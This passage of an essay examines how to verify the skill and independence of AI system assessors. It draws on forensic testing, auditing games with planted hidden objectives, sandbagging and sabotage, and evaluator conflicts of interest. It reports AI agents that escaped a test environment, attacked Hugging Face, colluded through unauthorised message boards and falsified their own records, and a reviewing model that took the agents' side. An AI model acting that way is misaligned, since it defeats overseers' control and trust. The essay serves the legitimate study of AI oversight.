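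PCAST's 2016 report, which demanded outside studies of DNA software, also distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it can give accurate answers. It has validity as applied if the particular examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. PCAST held that only tests with known answers can establish that an examiner has this ability, and that neither experience nor a certificate can replace them. The distinction applies well beyond forensics. Even if an excellent procedure for testing scan software has been published, the firm the hospital hires may carry it out badly.

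### What fingerprint examiners got wrong

Fingerprint examiners had worked for about a century before anyone ran a large test of their accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. One print in each pair was of the kind people leave by accident at crime scenes, and the other was recorded deliberately. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They made the non-matching pairs difficult by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints.

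The examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons between prints from different sources. They missed true matches much more often, in 7.5 percent of comparisons between prints from the same source, and 85 percent of examiners missed at least one. The rate of wrong matches is fairly good, and these results are much better evidence of the profession's competence than a hundred years of examiners testifying confidently. Error rates vary between tests. In a different test, 109 American examiners wrongly declared matches 3.0 percent of the time before a second examiner checked their work.

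Ulery and colleagues also recorded whether participants were certified, and about 83 percent were. Of the five examiners who made the six wrong matches, three were certified, one was not, and one left the question blank. This is roughly what one would expect if certification made no difference. Five people are far too few to prove that it makes none, but the study does not support the idea that certified examiners are less likely to make wrong matches.

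No two examiners made the same wrong match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six errors. An AI buyer can add a similar check fairly cheaply by having another assessor repeat a few of the most important judgements without seeing the original report.

The study has some common weaknesses. Two of its four authors worked for the FBI Laboratory, most of the participants were volunteers, and all knew they were taking a test. It also measured examiners as a group, whereas a court or a buyer needs to know about one person. The average examiner made only about 24 of the 4,083 comparisons. By the formula used above for DNA software, an examiner with a perfect record on 24 comparisons could still have a true error rate of about 12 percent.

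### Blind tests in Houston

Houston's police laboratory was one of the worst examples in the 2009 report. An investigation had found poorly trained staff, serious analytical errors and invented results. The city later moved the work to a new body, the Houston Forensic Science Center. In 2015 the center began slipping mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work, and by November 2016 it was running blind tests in five sections, according to its release (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). The center noted that analysts in every American crime laboratory know when they are taking the proficiency tests required for accreditation.

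The scheme depends on case managers, who act as intermediaries between the police officers who request tests and the analysts who perform them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the Houston Law Review, calls such a system a necessary predicate for blind testing. An analyst who never speaks to the police cannot notice that no officer submitted a particular case. Case managers also shield the analyst from information that might bias the work, which is useful even when no blind test is under way.

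CSAFE (2025), a statistics centre for forensic evidence that worked with Houston on the fingerprint results, reports that the laboratory's quality staff put 376 prints into 144 mock cases over about two and a half years. Examiners made no wrong matches, according to Digital Podcast's episode notes for a discussion of the study by two specialists. Even on the generous assumption that all 376 prints offered a chance of a wrong match, the true rate of wrong matches could still be as high as 0.8 percent. But the examiners believed they were doing real work, so the result is probably worth more than a similar one from an open test.

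The firearms section's results are harder to interpret. Between December 2015 and June 2021, its examiners made 570 determinations in 51 blind cases, mostly about whether the same gun had fired two pieces of ammunition. None of the results was unsatisfactory. But where the true answer was a definite yes or no, the examiners called the comparison inconclusive about 40 percent of the time. They may have been properly cautious with poor samples, or they may have been avoiding mistakes, and an error rate that leaves out inconclusive answers can't distinguish the two. An assessor of AI systems can also avoid mistakes by ending every report with a call for further research, so a test should count non-answers too.

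Since 2019, Texas has also required most forensic analysts to hold a personal licence from its Forensic Science Commission. To get one, an analyst must have the required education, pass a written examination and take part in proficiency testing. The commission can suspend or revoke the licence, which gives it a power over individuals that a voluntary certificate does not. There seems to be no published evidence on whether Texas examiners have made fewer mistakes since licensing began.

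### The skills an AI assessor needs

AI assessment is harder to test than fingerprint comparison because it consists of several different jobs.

Assessing an AI system takes skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can really do. A model that fails a task may succeed when the assessor asks differently or gives it better tools, so an unskilled assessor will tend to report that a system is weaker than it is. Assessment also takes domain knowledge. Nobody will think to test software that looks for lung tumours on patients with scarred lungs unless they know that scarring can hide a tumour. Somebody also needs to know enough statistics to judge how much the test results can prove.

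Control testing means checking that a company's safeguards and procedures operate as the company describes them. An assessor might pick twenty fault reports at random and trace what the engineers did about each one. Financial auditors do this kind of work routinely, but it is unfamiliar to most machine-learning researchers, who know a great deal about elicitation. Few people have had reason to learn both skills, and even fewer are also trained in radiology.

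Brundage and colleagues therefore assess the competence of the team as a whole. They want it to have expertise in at least AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to include specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. If one organisation lacks some of this expertise, it should hire subcontractors, and a lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole assessment. The hospital should ask the firm which named person will do each part of the work. Otherwise it may judge the firm by a senior engineer's CV when a junior engineer will do the work.

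Much of the literature on AI auditing leaves open who should do the audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered specified no explicit auditor role, and more than 66 percent were concepts or proposals. In American aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a particular quality standard.

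### Personal credentials for AI work

Several organisations now offer AI credentials to individuals, and they examine rather different things.

ISACA, a professional body for people who audit computer systems, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. The multiple-choice examination covers AI governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. The IAPP, originally an association for privacy professionals, certifies AI governance professionals. Its multiple-choice examination covers how AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how organisations should manage its development and use. The credential is mainly for people who run governance programmes, although assessors may well list it on their CVs.

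ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes criteria for auditing AI, trains people to apply those criteria and examines them on particular schemes. Several training companies also certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A typical course lasts about a week and ends with an exam on planning and leading a management-system audit. Someone with this certificate should be able to tell whether the scan vendor has a procedure for investigating missed tumours and follows it.

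A candidate can pass any of these examinations without finding a fault in a working AI system. No published study appears to examine whether credential holders find more faults than other people do. The credentials are reasonable evidence that somebody knows the vocabulary, the relevant rules and the normal steps of an audit. That knowledge may be most of what the hospital needs for control testing, but it is very little of what the hospital needs for elicitation.

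### Searching for a planted fault

AI researchers have begun to use auditing games to measure how well assessors can find faults in a model. One group trains a model to have a specific fault, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Developers train models partly by scoring their answers, and a model can learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have reward hacking as a hidden objective, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One outward sign was that the model recommended bottled water too often.

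The result was encouraging because it showed that skilled people can find a fault that a model does not disclose. But it is a very rough measurement, since three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 percent, and all four attempts concerned the same fault. A team's result also depends on its tools and access, not just its skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, explains that the numbers are so small because human auditors cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, and because it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics.

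Anthropic addressed this by using AI agents as auditors, since an agent can start afresh each time. Its investigating agent found the same hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may overstate its ability. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to read the transcripts it picked out.

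Later games had more varied results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed classified only one of five correctly, and two of five after it was allowed to use more methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign ones. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated agent. He identified all five correctly, which would happen about 3 percent of the time by tossing a coin for each model.

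The agent's summaries and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and it got lost when the agent averaged over thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so this was an easy version of the problem. Anthropic also built the models, employed the auditor and published the result. Still, it tested its own auditor on known answers and published the details, which very few assessors have done.

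Sheshadri and colleagues have made such tests much easier to repeat. Their collection contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They released the models publicly and tried out an AI investigator with 13 sets of tools, running it 16 times on each model with each set. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. With its best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts, it succeeded in 58 percent. (The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and today's much stronger models would probably do better.)

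More tools did not always help. Given a set of transcripts from another auditing program, the investigator did slightly worse than with chat alone, partly because it followed the other program's leads and neglected its own. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Average success across tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. An assessor's score is therefore meaningless without a description of the test, and two assessors' scores can be compared only if they took the same test or tests of known difficulty.

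The scoring was also generous. The investigator could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct. That is sensible for comparing tools, but a hospital would not want to hire an assessor who reports nine faults that don't exist for every real one.

An assessor who misses a planted fault has not necessarily done anything wrong, because the people who set the test may have made a mistake that left the fault barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

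### A proficiency test for AI assessors

A proficiency test for people who want to assess scan software could use planted faults. Suppose a test-setter prepares ten versions of a product, each with one fault. One version misses small tumours on images from a certain make of scanner. Another comes with a validation study whose test scans also appear in the training data. Another has a maintenance log that records repairs nobody made. The firm in the hospital example examines all ten versions and finds seven of the faults.

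Its score is 70 percent, but its true rate, meaning the share it would find over a very long series of similar tests, could be quite different. If the true rate is p and the faults are independent of each other, the chance of finding exactly k out of n is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The usual 95 percent range runs from about 35 percent to about 93 percent, leaving out rates that would make the firm's result very surprising. A firm that typically finds 35 percent of faults would find seven or more in this test only about 2.5 percent of the time, and one that typically finds 93 percent would find seven or fewer about as rarely. So the firm may find nearly every fault or miss almost two in three. Larger tests narrow the range, though rather slowly.

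| Faults found | Score | 95 percent range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |

With a pass mark of seven out of ten, a weak assessor who finds only half of all faults would pass about 17 percent of the time, and a good one who finds 80 percent would fail about 12 percent of the time. The hospital also could not safely prefer a rival who found nine faults to an assessor who found seven, because an assessor with a true rate of 70 percent will find nine or more about 15 percent of the time. Ten faults are enough to identify an assessor who finds only one or two, but too few to rank competent firms.

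The test also needs versions with no planted fault, because an assessor who condemned every version would otherwise get full marks. Ten clean versions would be a start, but an assessor who raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26 percent. The marker needs a rule for real faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may have inherited such faults from the model they started with.

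Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually create them with a short burst of extra training, which may leave traces. The test-setter should therefore use several ways of planting faults, check that each fault is really there, and replace the set before the answers spread. A high score would still not prove that the assessor can find the faults that matter in a real product, though a low score on faults known to be clear would be strong evidence that the assessor cannot.

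The best test would be blind, as in Houston. An intermediary could send the assessor a doctored model as if it were an ordinary commission. This is practical when the assessor works remotely and never meets the developer. It would be much harder for an audit with weeks of staff interviews, where an open test may be the only realistic choice.

### The objection from a small field

Strict entry rules could do more harm than good in a field with so few qualified people. Exam requirements would favour large accounting firms, which can afford to put hundreds of employees through them, over five-person research groups. A law requiring ISACA's certificate, for example, would admit an accountant who had passed a multiple-choice exam, and would probably shut out most of the researchers who ran the auditing games. Rules requiring experience with the most advanced models would instead favour former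 employees of the companies that build them, whose ties to those companies would then be a problem.

Brundage and colleagues propose addressing the shortage of qualified assessors with a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and additional ones for specialities such as cybersecurity. People without any credential could still do limited technical work on an audit. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. These are sensible ways to keep the field open, but tiered certificates would have the same weakness as a single certificate unless candidates had to find faults to earn them.

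A performance test is fairer to small groups than a rule about qualifications, because it does not matter how a candidate learned to find faults. It would still cost money, and former laboratory staff would probably do well at it, since they know how models go wrong. That is a good reason to let them take part and to examine their ties to laboratories separately. For now, a published score would be better than a licence, because buyers could allow for its uncertainty and no one would lose the right to work over one poor result on a test with ten faults.

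Candidates should be able to try again with a new set of faults, but the public record should include every attempt. An assessor who finds only half of all faults has a 17 percent chance of passing the ten-fault test in one try, and a 43 percent chance of passing at least once in three.

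## Finding the assessor's ties to the developer

Suppose the testing firm takes a proficiency test and finds nine of the ten planted faults. The hospital then knows the firm can find faults in scan software, but not whether it would report one that embarrassed the vendor. Planted faults can't measure that, because the firm loses nothing by reporting them. But the hospital can look for reasons the firm might keep quiet.

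### An inventory of ties

| Tie | How it could bend a finding | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and share of revenue | The assessor softens a report to keep a client | Contracts, accounts, a direct question about last year's income |
| Shares and bonuses | A bad finding makes the assessor poorer | Signed declarations from each team member |
| Free computing credits | The assessor avoids offending a supplier | The report's methods section and footnotes |
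| Dependence on model access | The assessor fears losing access to the next model | The access agreement, the list of past work |
| Past employment | The assessor trusts old colleagues too easily, or resents them | CVs, professional networking sites |
| Future employment | The assessor hopes for a job | A question about current job talks, later staff moves |
| Family and friends | Criticism would hurt someone close | Declarations, sometimes press reports |
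| Shared funders | A finding could damage a donor's investment or cause | Donor lists, grant databases, tax filings |
| Advice on the same system | The assessor marks its own work | Past contracts, the system's technical documents |
| Developer's control over publication | Unwelcome findings disappear or lose their force | The contract, any statement about redactions |

The hospital should send this list to the firm and ask for a written answer on every line. The answers should cover the firm, the people who will do the work and the members of their households. They should include amounts and dates, because "some past work for the vendor" could mean a morning's advice in 2021 or half of last year's income. The hospital should then check what it can against public sources, and ask again just before the firm delivers its report, in case any ties have changed.

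If the vendor supplies a finished report, the hospital can look for the same information there. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template in which auditors report how they were selected, what conflicts of interest they have, how they are paid and what access they had. If the report omits any of these, the hospital has reason to ask about it.

An assessor can have a strong reason to please the vendor even when the vendor pays nothing for the assessment. Suppose a hospital pays a firm $40,000 to assess a vendor's AI system. The firm also tests other products for the vendor at $50,000 each, and expects ten more of these jobs. If a harsh report to the hospital would raise the chance of losing all ten by 40 percentage points, the firm expects it to cost 0.4 × 10 × $50,000 = $200,000 in revenue, five times the hospital's fee.

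Individual assessors can also have financial ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell. They also warn about assessors who later take jobs at companies they assessed. As an example of a conflict from advisory work, they cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts.

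Access to models can matter more than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. There are only a few of the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses access to one cannot replace it the way an accounting firm can replace a lost client.

Ties can also make an assessor too harsh. A former employee, for example, may have left on bad terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests disclosure and recusal (standing aside from a case) for financial conflicts, but finds political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain. Reading an assessor's published work will reveal more about their outlook than a declaration form will.

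### What today's evaluators disclose

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, so no developer could easily threaten its payroll, but it does use large amounts of model time that they provide for free. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* recorded commitments of around $71 million over six months.

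METR also appears to have tightened its donation rules. Barnes, its founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

Some ties remain. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes six pieces of work on Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring, so METR could lose a good deal if its relations with Anthropic soured. Outsiders also can't assume they know every tie, because METR sorts information, including information about funding and its relationships with laboratories,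 into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Readers therefore depend on METR's promise to disclose, in each assessment of a company, any conflict it could not remove.

Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing whether models deceive people, takes the opposite view of fees. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses fees whose payment or amount depends on the findings. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. The rules are sensible, but the published list sets no limit on how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer and doesn't cover family ties, so a buyer should ask about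 both.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations. Its *Support us* page also lists contracts with large AI companies, such as Google, and with the British government.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither needs developers' fees. But both have relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test unreleased models, so they still depend on developers for access. Their governments also have views about the AI industry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that the White House wants the industry to police itself, which is a reason to ask how free CAISI is to publish bad news. The British institute is also a funder and partner of METR, so agreement between the two counts as slightly less than two independent opinions.

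CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the questions, but it does not affect developers that decline to take part.

Commercial testers have the most ordinary conflict of interest, since they want more business. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, also became a tester for CAISI's predecessor. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* presents it as an advantage that developers can choose whether to share their results with the government. That choice would let a developer share only its good results. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent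 of Scale. A buyer who checked Scale's owners only when Scale signed the government agreement would have missed this.

### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems for AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that it was involved.

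Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, explained on LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

The obvious worry was that o3 had seen the answers. No evidence has emerged that it had, but Epoch could not rule it out at the time. The late disclosure made people suspicious of a result that may have been sound. Epoch then explained what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so it could check OpenAI's scores. It also promised to be clearer with future contributors from the start about funding and data access.

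In April 2025 Epoch tested OpenAI's public release of o3, which scored about 10 percent. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because OpenAI had used a different version then and probably much more computing power. But Epoch did publish a result that was awkward for a company that had paid it. The funding was a much smaller problem than the secrecy, which Epoch could have avoided by refusing the contract term.

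### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to look into it. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

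The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had worked out how to falsify parts of their own records. These findings are some evidence of METR's independence, because a company seeking a whitewash would not have wanted them.

METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That is less than 1 percent of the $71 million METR had just raised, so the money probably had little influence. The more interesting tie is that METR used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis, because there was far too much material for three people to read. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents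 it was reviewing and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

OpenAI had more influence over the scope. It chose the dates the investigation covered, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. METR also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

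OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR had included more than a hundred in a private version. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

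METR explains in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a report like this might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It admits that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its main claims. Few assessors have been this frank about a conflict of interest, but a reader still can't tell which sentences would have been different without it.

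One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's future access and free credits depended on OpenAI's goodwill, but thought the investigators had done a great job in the circumstances. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data turned out to be incomplete. Both have a point. The report is a serious outside analysis of an incident whose scope OpenAI set, and it is much better than having only OpenAI's account.

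METR kept its access. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee published new weaknesses they had found during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR may have kept its access because OpenAI tolerates criticism or because the August report was gentle enough, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

In September Curi reported that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. Axios had reported the appointment on 9 September, two weeks after METR published its findings.

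The point about funding is true but has little to do with a marriage. The point about timing is a better answer, but board appointments usually take some time to arrange, and METR's reply, as Curi reports it, does not include when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat. That date matters most, because the appointment cannot have affected the report if the talks began after 26 August.

Christiano's connections to both organisations also long predate the appointment. He used to work at OpenAI, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. A full inventory in July would have included these facts. It is not obvious which way they would sway an investigator, since Christiano is known for taking the dangers of AI seriously. Curi does not report that the marriage changed any finding. Since the appointment, though, the tie has been direct enough that METR should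 keep this investigator off future assessments of OpenAI, or at least disclose the marriage prominently in each one.

### Testing the evaluators against AEF-1

AEF-1 is a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves and released at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced speakers from METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, among others, including a former acting director of CAISI. According to METR's *Careers*, METR contributed to the standard. SecureBio, a group that tests whether AI could help people misuse biology, co-developed it and has published how it meets the standard's main conditions.

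Under the condition on access and resources, an assessor must have enough of both to do the job. SecureBio requests models as close as possible to the version that the public will use, as well as versions without safety filters, and tells readers if its access was inadequate. In the Hugging Face case, METR's access fell short because it did not get to run the main model, but it met the duty to disclose by clearly reporting this and the gaps in its data.

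SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. It does not let developers control its work, and it discloses funding and other relevant conflicts of interest. AEF-1's condition on conflicts of interest therefore allows developers to pay assessors. Apollo's ban on contingent fees fits the condition well, and so does METR's disclosure of its free credits. Epoch's original handling of FrontierMath would have failed it, although AEF-1 did not exist then.

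The analytic autonomy condition gives the evaluator control over the methods, the interpretation and the writing. Developers may read the report before publication to identify confidential business information. METR's investigation only partly meets the condition, because METR chose its methods but OpenAI set the dates and had some effect on the report's tone. SecureBio's version does not separately address who chooses the questions. This is a serious gap, because a developer can avoid a bad answer by excluding the question.

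The condition on transparent methods and results requires an evaluator to give readers enough detail to interpret its findings. METR does this very well, with long accounts of its data, its errors and the weaknesses of its AI assistants. The Scale arrangement looks weak by comparison, because a developer could keep an entire result from the government.

The last condition protects sensitive information. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, but does not let developers hide unfavourable findings. It also states whether any redaction affects its conclusions, as METR did. But OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information was wider than SecureBio would allow, even if OpenAI used it with restraint.

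The government institutes raise few concerns about fees, but their autonomy is harder to judge because ministers or officials may influence what they publish. For Booz Allen and similar firms, both fees and autonomy depend on each client's contract. AEF-1 is a good list of questions to ask any of these bodies, but it is weaker as a guarantee because the organisations that wrote it must also follow it.

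### The argument over a small field

Some White House officials and AI executives think that existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies, according to Curi. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. To a sceptical outsider, the people who build the models, test them and fund the tests seem to belong to one group of a few hundred, some of them married to each other.

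If evaluators are too friendly with companies, their reports will probably be too mild, whereas ties to a movement worried about catastrophe might make them too alarming. These biases don't cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still go easy on the company that gives it access.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating what models can do. Their argument about competence is strong. The Hugging Face investigators had less than a week on site to make sense of more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Very few people without experience of advanced models could have done it. The alternatives that Curi describes also have problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories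 review each other's models, but the reviewers would then be the developers' fierce rivals instead of their friends. Booz Allen's head of AI criticised existing tests for concentrating on performance. He may be right, but his company also sells evaluations and so has a financial interest in the matter.

The shortage of experts justifies hiring people who used to work at a laboratory, but it is a much weaker reason for putting someone on the team that assesses their spouse's organisation or last year's employer. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, so METR should usually be able to choose someone else, although a very specialised or urgent job might make that difficult. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests rotating evaluators so that nobody grows too familiar with one company.

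Shared beliefs are harder to deal with than shared staff, because replacing one person with a like-minded colleague leaves the beliefs in place. A buyer could ask someone with a different outlook to review the evidence. For the Hugging Face report, that might be a computer security specialist with no connection to AI safety groups.

### What disclosure does to advice

Most of the rules above rely on disclosure, on the theory that people who know about a conflict of interest will take it into account. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested that theory in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated how much money was in jars of coins after seeing each jar briefly from a distance and getting advice from other participants who had looked at it more closely.

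Advisers who earned more when the volunteers guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the volunteers guessed high suggested about $20 when the volunteers weren't told of this conflict, and about $24 when they were. The volunteers' estimates in the three situations averaged about $14, $17 and $18.

The people receiving the advice guessed about $3 below it when they didn't know about the conflict, and about $6 below it when they did. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, which was more than the extra discount of about $3. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

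This was a game with coins, in which the advisers had no reputation to protect and nobody could check their reasoning. An AI evaluator that publishes its methods has much more to lose, so the effect could well be smaller. No comparable experiment on AI evaluators seems to exist. The main lesson, that readers don't know how much to discount an assessment, probably still applies. Even a very attentive reader could not work out a correction from METR's footnote, for example.

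Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A hospital should therefore ask for declarations before it hires an assessment firm, while the firm can still replace a team member or give up a side contract. If the firm gets 30 percent of its income from the vendor and can't change that, the hospital should hire another firm.

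## Deciding who selects and pays the assessor

A hospital can turn down a testing firm that gets too much of its income from the vendor. A regulator that wants every large developer assessed cannot do this, because if developers pay, any firm that does the work will come to depend on them. The regulator can instead change who selects the assessor and who pays. Researchers have studied such changes quite carefully in factories and town halls, but not in AI companies.

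### What an honest report costs the assessor

In an invented example, a developer pays an assessor $2 million a year, and the assessor hopes to keep the work for another five years. It then finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will replace it. The expected cost of honesty is

0.5 × 5 × $2 million = $5 million.

A regulator could try to outweigh this by punishing dishonesty. It might pay for back-checks, in which a second party repeats part of an assessment to see whether the first was accurate. If back-checks catch 10 percent of false reports, hiding the fault costs the assessor a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed $50 million to make honesty more profitable. That is 25 years of fees from this client, and a small testing firm would go bankrupt long before it had paid that much.

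In general, honesty pays if

c × F > d × n × w,

where c is the chance of catching a false report, F is the penalty, d is the chance of dismissal after an honest one, n is the number of years at stake and w is the annual fee.

Losing a licence is a more realistic penalty than a huge fine. Suppose the assessor has several clients, each worth $10 million over five years, and would lose its licence and all of them if a back-check exposed a false report. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $1 million per client, so honesty is more profitable only if the assessor has more than five clients. It would need to work for all six companies in the White House accord, and even then the calculation works only if the other five would not hold a harsh report against it.

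If a regulator assigns assessors by lot, the developer can't dismiss the assessor or influence its next assignment. The $5 million cost disappears, so a modest penalty is enough. Random assignment doesn't address free computing credits, the hope of a job at the developer, or bribes.

If developers keep rehiring lenient assessors and dropping strict ones, lenient firms will end up with most of the work, even though most assessors probably don't calculate whether a lie would be profitable.

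### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits. Private auditors visit many of these plants three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

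Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied polluting plants that chose and paid their own auditors. They found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, auditors were probably often skipping measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009 and covered 473 plants. For 240 of them, nothing changed. For the other 233, which the researchers picked at random, the arrangement changed in four ways:

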